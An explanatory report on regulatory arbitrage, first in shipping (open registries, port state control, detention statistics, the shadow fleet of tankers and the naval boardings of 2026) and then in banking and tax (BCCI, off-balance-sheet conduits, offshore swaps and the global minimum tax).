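Flags are hard to compare by how many of their ships sink, fail inspections or leave their crews unpaid, because registries have very different fleets. The figures in UNCTAD's 2025 review show that the results depend heavily on the unit of comparison.

| Flag, January 2025 | Share of the world's ships | Share of carrying capacity | Average ship, in deadweight tons |
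|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 4.9% | 17.4% | 76,000 |
| Panama | 7.6% | 15.2% | 43,000 |
| Marshall Islands | 3.8% | 12.5% | 72,000 |
| China | 9.1% | 5.6% | 13,000 |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 1.4% | 2,600 |

The three largest open registries have 16% of the world's ships but 45% of its shipping capacity. If their ships made up 30% of all losses in a year, a critic of open registries could say that this was nearly twice their share of ships, and a defender could say that it was only two-thirds of their share of capacity.

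Age also complicates the comparison because it varies with ship type. *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) reports that about 42% of merchant ships are more than 20 years old, but these make up only 17% of the world's capacity. More than half of general cargo ships are that old, while container ships tend to be much newer. A registry with many small cargo ships will therefore usually have an older fleet than one with large container ships.

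Suppose inspectors detain 8% of the old ships they inspect and 2% of the newer ones, whatever the flag. If 10% of one registry's inspected ships were old and 60% of another's were, their detention rates would be 2.6% and 5.6%. The second registry would look more than twice as bad, even though both supervised ships of similar age equally well.

But adjusting fully for age can hide real differences between registries, because a registry decides which ships to accept. Panama recently imposed age limits, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. If those limits reduce accidents, Panama deserves some of the credit, but comparing only ships of the same age would hide that effect.

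The available ratings suggest that the largest open registries are not generally bad. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports on the International Chamber of Shipping's yearly assessment, which uses 19 criteria, including port inspection results and the treaties each state has ratified. The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one potential negative mark. China, Greece, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore did equally well. The Chamber represents shipowners, who benefit from open registries, and ratifying a treaty doesn't prove a state enforces it. The inspection results are better evidence, because they come from officials in the ports that ships visit.

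A flag's inspection results can differ by region. Port authorities in Europe and in the Asia-Pacific region rank flags by their inspection records, with the best on a white list and weaker ones on a grey or black list. In 2025 Panama was on the European grey list but the Asia-Pacific white list, according to Lloyd's List. The two regions may have inspected different parts of Panama's large fleet, so a single grade for a flag can cover ships in very different condition.

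Gabon's registry is much worse. In 2018, Gabon authorised a company based in the United Arab Emirates to run it, and by 2024 it was the fastest-growing registry by tonnage because it had attracted the "shadow fleet" of old tankers that often carry sanctioned oil. The EU and the United Kingdom sanctioned the company in July 2025, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho found no apparent change in how it operated. Private management alone doesn't explain Gabon's poor record, since private companies also run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries.

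Panama, by contrast, screened new ships more strictly, improved its own inspections and identified high-risk ships before they reached European ports. It lost about 5% of its tonnage during this period but regained its place on the European white list, according to The Maritime Executive.

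## What has brought badly run ships under control, and what has failed?

Panama had a commercial reason to screen its ships more strictly. Inspectors in foreign ports board ships more often if their flag has a poor record, and a ship that fails an inspection can lose days of income. This system, called port state control, lets a government act against a badly run foreign ship without having to show that the ship lacks a genuine link to its flag.

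### From the *Amoco Cadiz* to the Paris agreement

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its crude oil. Several European countries had just agreed to check working conditions on foreign ships, and after the spill they decided to check safety and pollution as well. Fourteen European countries signed the resulting agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (the Paris MoU), in 1982. It now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia's membership is suspended.

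Eight other regional agreements followed, and the United States runs its own system. Members of the Asia-Pacific agreement, in force since 1994, made 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections by its own members that year.

The legal basis is that a port, unlike the high seas, is part of a country's territory. A ship that enters voluntarily has to accept conditions there, and officials can physically stop it from leaving. In the Paris region, the process works as follows:

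1. Officials score each ship's risk. Since 2011 the score has reflected the ship's type, age and past inspections, and the records of its flag, its classification society and the company that runs it.
2. The score determines how often inspectors come aboard, which is about every six months for a high-risk ship, every year for a standard one and every two or three years for a low-risk one.
3. An inspector checks the certificates and the general condition of the ship, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. The owner can fix minor faults later.
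4. If the ship is a clear danger to its crew or the sea, inspectors detain it until they have verified the repairs. ABS, a classification society, notes that they may let it sail to another port if the first one can't do the work.
5. Members can ban a ship from all their ports if inspectors have detained it repeatedly, if it fails to go to the agreed repair yard, or if it leaves while under detention. A first ban lasts at least three months, and later ones last longer.
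6. The Paris MoU publishes the results for every ship, and grades flags on a white, grey or black list.

The members issued only 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, 33 of them for repeated detentions. Detentions are more common and can be expensive. The ship-vetting firm RightShip, in *The Inspection Iceberg*, counted more than 77,400 inspections worldwide in 2025. Of these, 3.6% led to a detention, and detained ships lost an average of 5.6 days. An owner who earns $20,000 a day from a ship would lose $112,000 in that time, before paying for repairs.

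### No more favourable treatment

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If ports could enforce a safety treaty only against ships from member states, an owner could escape it by registering in a country that had stayed out. The main shipping treaties prevent this with a "no more favourable treatment" clause. Under this clause, a port state that has joined the treaty applies the treaty's standards to every foreign ship that enters its ports, including ships from countries that haven't joined.

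A shipowner gains little if the state where the ship is registered has not joined the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which sets minimum standards for seafarers' pay, hours and living conditions. A ship from a member state carries a labour certificate, and an inspector who finds it in order may look no further. A ship from a non-member has no certificate, so the inspector has to examine the contracts, cabins and records of working hours, which may take longer.

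The clause extends only the standards that governments have already agreed to, so it can't make up for a weak treaty. It also has no effect in the ports of countries that haven't joined the treaty.

### How the Paris MoU grades flags

The lists use three years of inspections and a fixed yardstick, a detention rate of 7%. A flag with *N* inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

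0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93)

and on the white list if they fall below

0.07*N* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93).

A flag whose detentions fall between the two limits is on the grey list. The square-root term allows for chance and matters most for flags with few inspections. Palau's ships had 517 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives limits of about 46 and 26. Inspectors detained them 60 times, so Palau is on the black list. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections, which gives limits of 433 and 369. Inspectors detained them 338 times, so Panama is on the white list.

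The Paris MoU's 2025 lists have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. Its first such lists, in the *Annual Report 1999*, had 29 black flags. Several large registries have improved a great deal since then.

| Flag | Detention rate and list, 1997–99 | Detention rate and list, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Belize | 31.4%, black | 13.5%, black |
| Turkey | 21.9%, black | 3.8%, white |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 17.4%, black | 7.8%, grey |
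| Malta | 11.1%, black | 2.8%, white |
| Cyprus | 10.8%, black | 3.0%, white |
| Panama | 10.4%, black | 5.9%, white |
| Liberia | 4.9%, white | 4.4%, white |

Some of this movement reflects a general trend, because the average detention rate fell from about 9% to 4% while the yardstick stayed at 7%. Panama's rate fell by a little less than the average, so it might still be on the black list if the yardstick had fallen too. Malta and Cyprus improved by much more. Both joined the EU in 2004 and had to adopt its shipping laws, so the lists weren't the only pressure on them.

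Registries seem to care about their grade. In 1999 Cypriot officials complained to the European Commission that inspectors were victimising their flag, according to MarineLink's *Cyprus Complains To EC About Ship Detention Rates* (1999). Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026) reports that Cyprus now publishes its own 51-page analysis of its ships' inspections, which confirms its place on the white lists. A good grade also directly benefits owners, because a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit.

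### Have inspections made ships safer?

Long-run detention rates alone are not enough to tell what has worked and what has failed. In the Paris region, the share of inspections that led to a detention rose from 3.65% in 1991 to 11.21% in 1995, then fell to 9.15% in 1999. It was around 5% from 2005 to 2008, according to Offshore Energy's *2008 Annual Report on Port State Control*, and about 3% in 2019. By 2025 it had risen to 4.18%, and the Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any particular kind of fault. The Asia-Pacific rate was 3.13% in 2019, dropped during the pandemic, peaked at 4.32% in 2023 and was 3.53% in 2025.

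Inspectors probably became stricter or better at choosing which ships to board between 1991 and 1995, since the world's ships can hardly have become three times as dangerous in that time. The 1999 report attributed a small rise in detentions that year to more rigorous targeting.

Targeting inspections at risky ships makes the detention rate hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 ships visit a port and 100 of them are in bad condition. Inspectors who board 200 at random will find about 20 bad ships, a detention rate of 10%. If they instead use a scoring system to choose the 200 and find 80 bad ships, the rate rises to 40%. If owners then repair half the bad ships and inspectors find 40 of the remaining 50, the rate is 20%, double the original figure even though the fleet is in better condition.

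The same problem affects comparisons between flags. Serghios Serghiou, a Cypriot shipping official, said in 1999 that "when a flag is being targeted, you cannot draw inferences on the whole fleet". Inspectors check more of the worst ships under a black-listed flag, which can help keep the flag on the list. But from 2023 to 2025, they detained ships in 32% of inspections under Cameroon's flag and 1.3% under Norway's, a difference too large for targeting alone to explain.

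Studies that follow individual ships give better evidence. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) uses 4,080 observations from Sweden's maritime authority between 1996 and 2001. A ship's age, type and flag predicted how many deficiencies inspectors would find. In 874 repeated inspections, ships had 63% fewer deficiencies the next time.

This is a large drop, and it makes sense, since inspectors tell the owner exactly what to fix. But part of it could be chance, because a ship that has an unusually bad inspection will tend to do better next time even if nobody changes how it is run. The repeat inspections also leave out bad ships whose owners kept them away from Sweden. And having fewer faults on inspection day does not necessarily make a ship less likely to sink.

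Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, instead estimated how inspections changed the probability that a ship would have an accident. They combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with casualty records from three sources over six years. They could measure an effect for very serious casualties, which matter most and include the loss of a ship or a life, but not for less serious ones.

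*Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) found that inspecting a ship very often did not necessarily make an accident less likely, and could even be associated with a higher risk. This may be because inspectors visit dangerous ships more often. But preparing for repeated inspections also leaves crews less time in port for maintenance and rest.

The Paris members' switch to risk scoring in 2011 fits the view that fewer, well-chosen inspections can replace routine ones. Between 2008 and 2017, according to SWZ Maritime, inspections fell from roughly 24,000 to 18,000 a year, while the number of different ships inspected stayed at about 15,000. Detentions fell from about 1,200 to 700. If inspectors were concentrating on riskier ships, the share of inspections that led to detention should have risen, but it fell from about 5% to 4%. This suggests that ships improved,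 unless the worst ones had gone elsewhere.

Detention doesn't change how some owners run their ships. In 2025 the Asia-Pacific authorities identified 52 ships that inspectors had detained at least three times within twelve months. The owners of these ships seem to treat detention as a normal running cost. In January 2026 the authorities began publishing lists of the best and worst companies, which makes it harder for an operator to escape a bad record by changing a ship's flag or name.

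### Do bad ships move to laxer ports?

An owner who expects to fail an inspection in Rotterdam could send the ship to ports with fewer or more lenient inspectors. Knapp and Franses (2006), in *The Global View on Port State Control*, compared detentions across several regional systems and found that the differences came mainly from the port states and how they treated deficiencies, not necessarily from the ships' age, size, flag, classification society or owner. Two similar ships with the same broken fire pump could therefore have quite different chances of detention, depending on the port.

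Detention rates also vary by region today. In the Black Sea, inspectors detained 9.07% of the ships they inspected in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. On the same basis, the rate was about 6.3% in the Asia-Pacific region and 4.7% in the Paris region. The Black Sea rate may be higher because bad ships moved there from stricter ports, or because its ports have always handled older ships on short local routes. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to track ships after a detention and see whether they stopped calling at strict ports.

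Bans make Europe's seas safer, but a banned ship that isn't scrapped has to trade somewhere else, so another region may get it. The regional agreements reduce this effect by exchanging inspection data and running joint campaigns. But politics can interrupt the exchange. The Asia-Pacific database is in Moscow, and its link to the Paris region's database is suspended.

Most owners can't choose their ports freely. A ship carrying grain for Rotterdam has to go there, or its owner will lose the contract. Port state control works best against ships whose trade depends on a port with strict inspectors.

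### Unions and the labour convention

Seafarers' unions also use ports to influence pay on ships under foreign flags. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a worldwide alliance of unions, negotiates minimum pay for crews with shipowners. If an owner refuses to agree, dockworkers in a strongly unionised port may decline to load or unload the ship. This pressure can lead an owner to pay the agreed wage even if the ship is registered in a country with no minimum wage for seafarers.

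This pressure works only where unions are strong and the law lets port workers act in support of another crew. European courts have also limited it. When the ferry company Viking Line planned to move a ship from the Finnish to the Estonian flag to save on wages, the ITF and a Finnish union opposed the move. In 2007 the CJEU held that such action restricted the company's freedom to establish itself in another member state. The unions could justify it only if jobs or conditions were really under threat and the action went no further than necessary.

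The 2006 labour convention made some of the unions' demands law and made port inspectors responsible for checking compliance. In 2025, inspectors in the Paris region recorded 51,797 deficiencies, about a fifth of which concerned the convention. Its rules apply to ships that unions never reach, and an unpaid sailor can complain to an inspector even in a port without a union.

Inspectors may still miss much of the abuse. During a three-month campaign on wages and contracts in 2024, Paris MoU members inspected 3,863 ships and detained 30 (0.78%) for wage or contract faults. The Paris MoU took this as a sign of good compliance, but the organisers announce such campaigns in advance, and an inspector who reads a payroll can't easily tell whether the crew received the money.

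### Classification societies and insurers

A ship needs certificates from a classification society to trade, so these societies could in principle stop a dangerous ship before it reaches any port. In the 1990s they often failed to do so. When Paris inspectors examined large, older bulk carriers in 1999, they found eight with structural defects serious enough for detention. Defects found during the campaign included holes in decks and cracked supports. Members of the leading societies' association had surveyed all the detained ships.

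The Paris MoU began publishing each society's record that year. It held a society responsible for at least one serious fault in 24% of detentions in 1999 and 22% in 2000, according to its *Annual Report 2000*. The share had fallen to 15% in 2019 and 10% in 2020 (Paris MoU, 2021). Publication may have helped, because a society's record now affects how often inspectors board the ships it certifies. But the EU also tightened its law on these societies after the tanker *Erika* broke up off France in December 1999, so the fall can't be attributed to publication alone.

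Large classification societies now have much better records than some small ones. In 2025, inspectors blamed the Norwegian society DNV for serious faults in 8 detentions out of 6,078 inspections. They blamed the minor societies that the Paris MoU groups as "other" in 11 detentions out of 95 inspections. An owner who wants a lenient surveyor can still find one, but the ship is then more likely to be inspected.

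Insurers have similar power over ships. Under an international convention on oil pollution, a tanker carrying a large cargo of oil must have insurance against spills, and ports can turn away tankers without it. Insurers who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to reject the worst ships. The Asia-Pacific authorities have agreed to run a campaign to check certificates for this insurance, as the Paris members had already done.

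Control through insurance works only while shipowners need reputable insurers. From December 2022, the G7 countries let their companies insure and carry Russian crude oil only if it sold at or below a set price. Because Western insurers covered most of the world's tankers, the rule affected many ships that the G7 had no other power over. But some owners switched to little-known insurers outside the G7, and it is unclear whether those insurers could pay for a major spill.

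### Ship recycling, a rule that depends on the flag

Scrapping ships is dangerous, and old ships contain asbestos, oil and other hazardous materials. The EU's Ship Recycling Regulation requires owners to scrap EU-flagged ships at approved yards. PortNews counted 41 of these, with 34 in the EU and Norway, six in Turkey and one in the United States. Yards in South Asia scrap most ships and pay more for the steel, so an owner can earn up to €3 million more by selling a ship there.

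The duty ends if the ship gives up its EU flag before its last voyage. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)52* (2025), EU-flagged ships made up about 13% of the world fleet in 2023, but less than 7% of the ships scrapped that year still flew an EU flag. The Commission concluded that reflagging shortly before recycling had "considerably undermined" the regulation.

Changing a ship's flag weeks before scrapping looks like avoision through relabelling, because the ship, its materials and often its beneficial owner stay the same. The price difference gives owners a strong motive, and such a late change has few other explanations. Still, these figures don't prove that half of the ships changed flags to escape the rule. Ships with EU flags may be younger than average, and some owners sell old ships to buyers who use them for years under another flag.

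One rule in the same regulation applies whatever flag a ship flies. According to the European Commission's *Ships*, foreign ships that call at EU ports or anchorages also have duties, chiefly to keep an inventory of the hazardous materials on board. An owner can't avoid these duties by reflagging, only by keeping the ship away from EU ports and anchorages. Officials still have to enforce the rule, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)52* (2025) mentions weak enforcement of the inventory rules.

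It would be hard to turn the scrapping duty itself into a port rule. Inspectors have power over a ship because its owner wants it to leave port and come back, but a ship bound for a scrapyard in Bangladesh won't come back. To get round this, the Commission has studied a fund that would collect money while ships still need EU ports. The owner of every ship would pay into it when the ship used those ports, and would get the money back after recycling the ship properly.

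The Hong Kong Convention has set international minimum standards for ship recycling since June 2025. It should reduce the benefit of reflagging if enough flag states and countries with scrapyards enforce it, though some of its standards are lower than the EU's.

### The shadow fleet

The tankers that carry sanctioned oil are much harder to control. The British government estimated in July 2026 that more than 700 ships carried three quarters of Russia's sanctioned oil (Cook, 2026, *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker*). Many of these ships pass through the English Channel or the Mediterranean without stopping. The Paris MoU admits that its inspection system does not cover ships that cross its members' waters without calling at a port.

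The flag lists also miss flags whose ships are rarely inspected. Gabon's registry grew by taking in these tankers, but inspectors in the Paris region examined only two Gabonese ships in 2025 and detained neither. A flag needs 30 inspections in three years to appear on any of the lists, so Gabon isn't on the black list. Its detention rate was above average in the Asia-Pacific region, where inspectors saw more of its ships.

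Western governments have put pressure on registries as well as on ships, and Panama, among others, has removed sanctioned tankers from its register. The owner loses a respectable flag but can keep the tanker in service by registering it with a less careful registry or, if none will accept it, by falsely claiming a flag.

A ship sails under a false flag if it claims a registration it doesn't have. The certificate may be forged or come from a company that pretends to run a country's registry. Unlike a flag of convenience, a false flag leaves the ship with no state that has a duty to inspect it or to investigate if it sinks. In 2025, the Paris and Asia-Pacific authorities reported growing concern about false flags and fraudulent certificates.

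Pressure on registries can therefore leave the most dangerous tankers with less supervision than before. One legal advantage is that a false flag gives no protection on the high seas, so a warship may board a tanker if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it has no nationality.

### What the boardings of 2026 achieved

European navies used their powers more often in 2026. On 14 June, British marines boarded the *Smyrtos*, a Cameroon-flagged tanker, in the English Channel, according to The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). On 13 November, an EU naval mission boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean and found it sailing under a false flag. Ship-tracking data had listed it under landlocked Zimbabwe. Around the start of December, Spanish commandos boarded a suspected shadow-fleet ship in the Indian Ocean, according to ABC News' *EU naval force boards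 vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026).

The EU boardings had modest results, because officials let both tankers go after proving that their declared status was false. *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (The Insider, 2026) reports that the EU force let the *Midag* continue its voyage after confirming that its flag was false. *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (gCaptain, 2026) reports that EU forces released the *Soufia1* after boarding it in the Arabian Sea and establishing that it had no nationality.

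The law of the sea clearly allows a warship to board a suspected stateless ship and check its papers, but lawyers disagree about what may happen next. Some think any state may then enforce its own laws against the ship, while others think a state needs some further connection to it. Even on the first view, the state needs a law that covers what the ship did and a court willing to apply it to conduct at sea.

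Britain kept the *Smyrtos*, but that has been a burden too. On 3 December, more than five months after the seizure, the ship was still anchored off the south coast of England with over 113,000 tonnes of oil on board, according to *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026). The seizure has taken one tanker and its cargo out of the trade, but it has also left Britain with the risk of a spill. To do the same with even a tenth of the fleet, European governments would need somewhere to keep about 70 tankers.

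Boardings may still discourage some owners, crews and insurers, but it is too early to measure that. An inspection at sea can also show who issued a ship's papers, which may help governments pursue the people behind a fraudulent registry. But a navy has to find each ship, reach it and risk a confrontation with Russia, whereas a port inspector waits for ships to arrive.

### Why port control doesn't reach these ships

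Shadow tankers load at Russian ports and usually unload in countries such as India or China, which have their own inspectors. China carried out 9,894 inspections in 2025, more than any other member of the Asia-Pacific agreement. Its officials can detain a tanker for a broken fire pump, but they have no duty to enforce European sanctions, and China wants the oil. Russia also inspects foreign ships, but it has an interest in letting these tankers sail.

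Countries have much weaker powers over ships passing their coasts than over ships in their ports. Ships have a right of passage through territorial waters and international straits, and a coastal state can generally interfere only on specific grounds, such as serious pollution. Denmark can't treat every tanker that leaves the Baltic as if it had docked in Copenhagen, and it benefits from the same right when its own ships pass other coasts.

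The strongest penalty in port state control is to ban a ship from entering port. An owner who carries grain to Rotterdam will pay for repairs to avoid a ban, but the owner of a tanker that sails only between Russia and India loses nothing if every port in Europe bans it.

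## What do banking and tax show about closing such exits?

Unlike the owners of shadow-fleet tankers, large banks and multinational companies can rarely do without the main Western markets, so regulators have more power over them. Even so, they have often moved business abroad, or described it differently, when a rule became expensive. Some AI researchers want to borrow the remedies financial regulators developed in response. For example, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes bank-style safety buffers for models that AI companies use internally.

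### BCCI and consolidated supervision

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers in London. Each national supervisor oversaw the part in its own country, and none had a full view of the group.

A banking group can easily hide losses when its banks are in different countries and no inspector can open all their books. Suppose one bank in a group has made a bad loan of $100 million. Just before an inspection, it sells the loan at full price to a sister bank in another country. The inspector finds $100 million in cash and has no right to open the sister bank's books.

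Authorities closed most of BCCI's operations on 5 July 1991, according to *BCCI lessons bank supervisors*. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main economies meet, had already drawn up an agreement in 1975 on how to divide the supervision of international banks, and had revised it in 1983. But the Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) explains that the agreement only recommended good practice, which members would work towards "according to the means available to them".

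The 1992 standards made consolidated supervision the norm. One authority in a bank's home country supervises the entire group and examines accounts that combine all its companies. Selling a bad loan to a sister bank doesn't remove it from these accounts, because the group still owns it. The standards also allow a host country to restrict or refuse a bank whose home supervisor falls short. International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Bank for International Settlements Considers Sanctions Against Central Banks* (1992) reported that the committee had considered barring such banks from running branches in the main industrial countries. The United States had already passed a law in 1991 that required foreign banks to be under consolidated supervision at home before opening new offices there.

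The standards spread widely. In 1996 the committee and a group that included offshore centres proposed ways to remove the remaining obstacles, and supervisors from 140 countries endorsed the proposals, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. It is much harder to say how many frauds the standards prevented, because failures like BCCI's were already rare.

Some contemporaries expected little from the Basle Committee's minimum standards. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that they did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. *International Banking*, a review by the US General Accounting Office, noted that cooperation between supervisors was still purely voluntary.

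A single supervisor also has to notice the problem. The insurer AIG had a group-wide supervisor in the United States, the Office of Thrift Supervision, yet trades by AIG's London office brought the company down in 2008. The bailout came to $182 billion (Levinson 2015, *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*).

### Off-balance-sheet vehicles before 2008

Combined accounts help only if they include everything that could cost the group money. Before 2008, banks used vehicles called conduits to keep assets off their balance sheets while still carrying the risk.

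Their reason was the rule on capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. If a bank must hold 8% capital against $100 million of loans, its owners have to put up $8 million. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2012), in *Securitization Without Risk Transfer*, describe how a conduit reduced this amount:

1. The bank set up a separate company, the conduit, which bought loans and securities that typically ran for three to five years.
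2. The conduit raised the money by selling short-term debt, mostly to money market funds. This debt usually fell due within 30 days, and the conduit repaid it by selling more.
3. The bank promised to repay investors if the conduit could not find new buyers. In exchange, it received the conduit's profits.

Regulators treated most of these promises as "liquidity guarantees", which formally did not cover assets already in default. A liquidity guarantee required at most a tenth of the usual capital, or $800,000 in the example. But the contracts usually defined default by something that changes slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on payments. The conduit's debt therefore almost always fell due before its assets counted as in default, and the bank had to pay. The guarantee protected investors about as well as the kind that required full capital, so the difference in required capital came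 mostly from the label.

Conduit debt doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors stopped renewing their loans to conduits. By December, conduit debt had dropped to $833 billion.

Acharya and colleagues then checked who lost money. Investors whose debt carried liquidity guarantees were repaid in full. Of the debt outstanding in July 2007, 2.5% had defaulted by the end of 2008, all of it under weaker guarantees. Most of the losses therefore stayed with the banks. Assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, commercial banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion. Stock investors seem to have understood which banks were exposed. In the three days around 9 August 2007, the share price of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about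 1.1 percentage points more than that of a bank with no conduits.

There is also good evidence that banks were seeking capital relief. Among large commercial banks, those with less equity relative to their assets made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees. Equity had no such link with the use of conduits whose guarantees brought no capital relief. If banks had mainly wanted cheap funding or a wider range of investors, both kinds should have appealed to them.

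The use of conduits also closely tracked the capital rules. Growth stalled in 2001, when American regulators discussed higher capital requirements for the guarantees after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had used similar vehicles. Growth resumed in 2004, after the regulators decided against a significant increase. Spain and Portugal did not allow the capital reduction, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

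After the crisis, other countries moved in the same direction. Since 2010, American accounting rules have required a bank to include a vehicle in its own accounts if the bank controls the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it. This is a substance test, since the vehicle's legal separateness no longer decides whether the bank must include it. US bank regulators ended the special capital treatment at the same time.

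Spain and Portugal provide the best evidence that such a test can close the exit, although two countries are a small sample. The test did not make their banks safe in general, and Spanish banks later needed a rescue because of ordinary property loans that had been on their books all along.

### Swaps without a parent's guarantee

Banks moved assets into conduits but still guaranteed them. A few years later, American banks continued trading much as before after removing guarantees.

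A swap is a contract to exchange payments, for instance a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. Swaps helped bring down large financial firms in 2008, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required more reporting of swaps and required common types to be traded on open electronic platforms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which wrote most of the detailed rules, had to decide when the rules would cover an American bank's affiliate in London. In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC gave less scrutiny to affiliates without a financial guarantee from their parent, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*.

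At the time, virtually all such contracts had a guarantee, so this trigger seemed to cover the market. But Levinson reports that the final text counted only "explicit" promises of support. A bank could therefore exempt a swap from many of the rules by deleting a few words from the contract. According to a lawyer's estimate, the five largest American banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts by mid-2014.

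Levinson found that American banks were trading as actively as ever, even though their reported monthly volume in one of the largest markets, euro interest-rate swaps between dealers, fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. The banks' London affiliates were now signing the contracts, and the data counted those trades as European because the American parent banks did not guarantee them.

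Whether this was avoision depends on what would happen if a London affiliate failed. If the parent really let it go bankrupt, the American financial system would face less risk, and removing the guarantee would be ordinary avoidance. The banks' lobbying group, SIFMA, took roughly this view. It told its members that the practice "reduces the perceived transmission of risk to the US financial system". It also said, in a memo described in Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Argues Against Regulatory Reach Overseas* (2014), that affiliates needed to compete with foreign banks on equal terms. Bank executives told Levinson that European trading platforms were turning them away to avoid American jurisdiction, and that some clients had threatened to leave.

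Critics thought a large bank would have to rescue its affiliate even without a guarantee, and that taxpayers might then have to rescue the bank. Investors said the prices they paid hardly changed when they lost the guarantee, which gives this view some support, since clients should want better terms for giving one up. Perhaps they expected the parent to pay regardless. They may also have had little choice, since JPMorgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

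The CFTC first responded in November 2013, when it told traders that US rules applied to any deal they arranged, negotiated or executed in the United States, even for an overseas affiliate, according to Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Bid on Cross Border Swaps Quashed* (2013). This made it harder to run a trade from New York and book it in London, but it did not affect trades that London staff handled themselves. In July 2014 the agency wrote to the five banks for information about the missing guarantees.

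CFTC chairman Timothy Massad wanted banks' offshore units to follow the agency's rules even if their parents were not explicitly liable, Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* reported. A June 2015 proposal covered part of this, the collateral that banks set aside for certain swaps, and the agency adopted a version in 2016. It proposed a broader rule in October 2016 but did not finish it before a new president took office. In 2020 it instead "largely ceded" its authority over overseas trading by American banks' foreign affiliates, according to Law360's *CFTC Scales Back Oversight of Cross-Border Swaps Trading*.

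The affiliates never escaped oversight completely. Levinson notes that banks still had to report their swaps to a central data store and that the Federal Reserve supervised their operations worldwide. That group-wide supervision did not depend on a guarantee.

### Does bank lending flow towards lighter rules?

Donald Lamson, a lawyer quoted by LeapRate, compared stricter rules in one country to "squeezing a balloon". Research on international lending suggests he was partly right.

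In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), Houston, Lin and Ma tracked lending and other investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 recipient countries between 1996 and 2007. These holdings grew by an average of 2.9% a year. Other things being equal, they grew about 2.25 percentage points faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most. Money also tended to leave countries with stricter capital rules, tougher audits and more independent supervisors. In separate data on 301 large banks, those from countries with stricter rules were more likely to open a branch or subsidiary where rules were lighter.

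Lax rules alone attracted little money, but they attracted much more where the recipient country had an advanced economy and protected property and creditors. In one set of estimates, a typical difference in creditors' legal rights had about five times the effect of a typical difference in rules on financial transparency. Banks seem to want light supervision in places where courts will still enforce their contracts, which fits the choice of London for swaps.

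These are statistical associations, and governments may also change their rules in response to flows of money. Houston and colleagues used several methods to reduce this problem and got similar results each time, but they do not claim to have eliminated it.

Moving to lighter rules is not always harmful. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross‐Border Bank Acquisitions* examined 916 cross-border takeovers and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets. Share prices rose more when the buyer's home rules were stricter, and the paper presents this as evidence that the process is mostly benign. A buyer from a stricter country might improve the bank it acquires. However, share prices measure gains to shareholders, and the public can bear losses that shareholders don't.

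The type of rule matters too. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2016), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Action*, found that foreign banks lent more to a country's companies and households when that country raised capital requirements for its own banks, but not when it tightened lending standards. This is probably because foreign banks often follow their home country's capital rules, while a lending standard, such as a cap on mortgage size relative to house price, can apply to every lender in the market, much as port state control applies to ships of every flag.

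### The global minimum tax

Tax officials have tried to make it pointless to move profits to a low-tax country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, coordinated a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. The tax began in 2024, and more than 60 countries and territories have introduced it, according to Thomas's July 2026 Reuters report on the OECD's results.

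Suppose a group reports €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. That is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum, a shortfall of €10 million, ignoring an allowance for local staff and buildings. The haven can collect the €10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may collect it, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates may.

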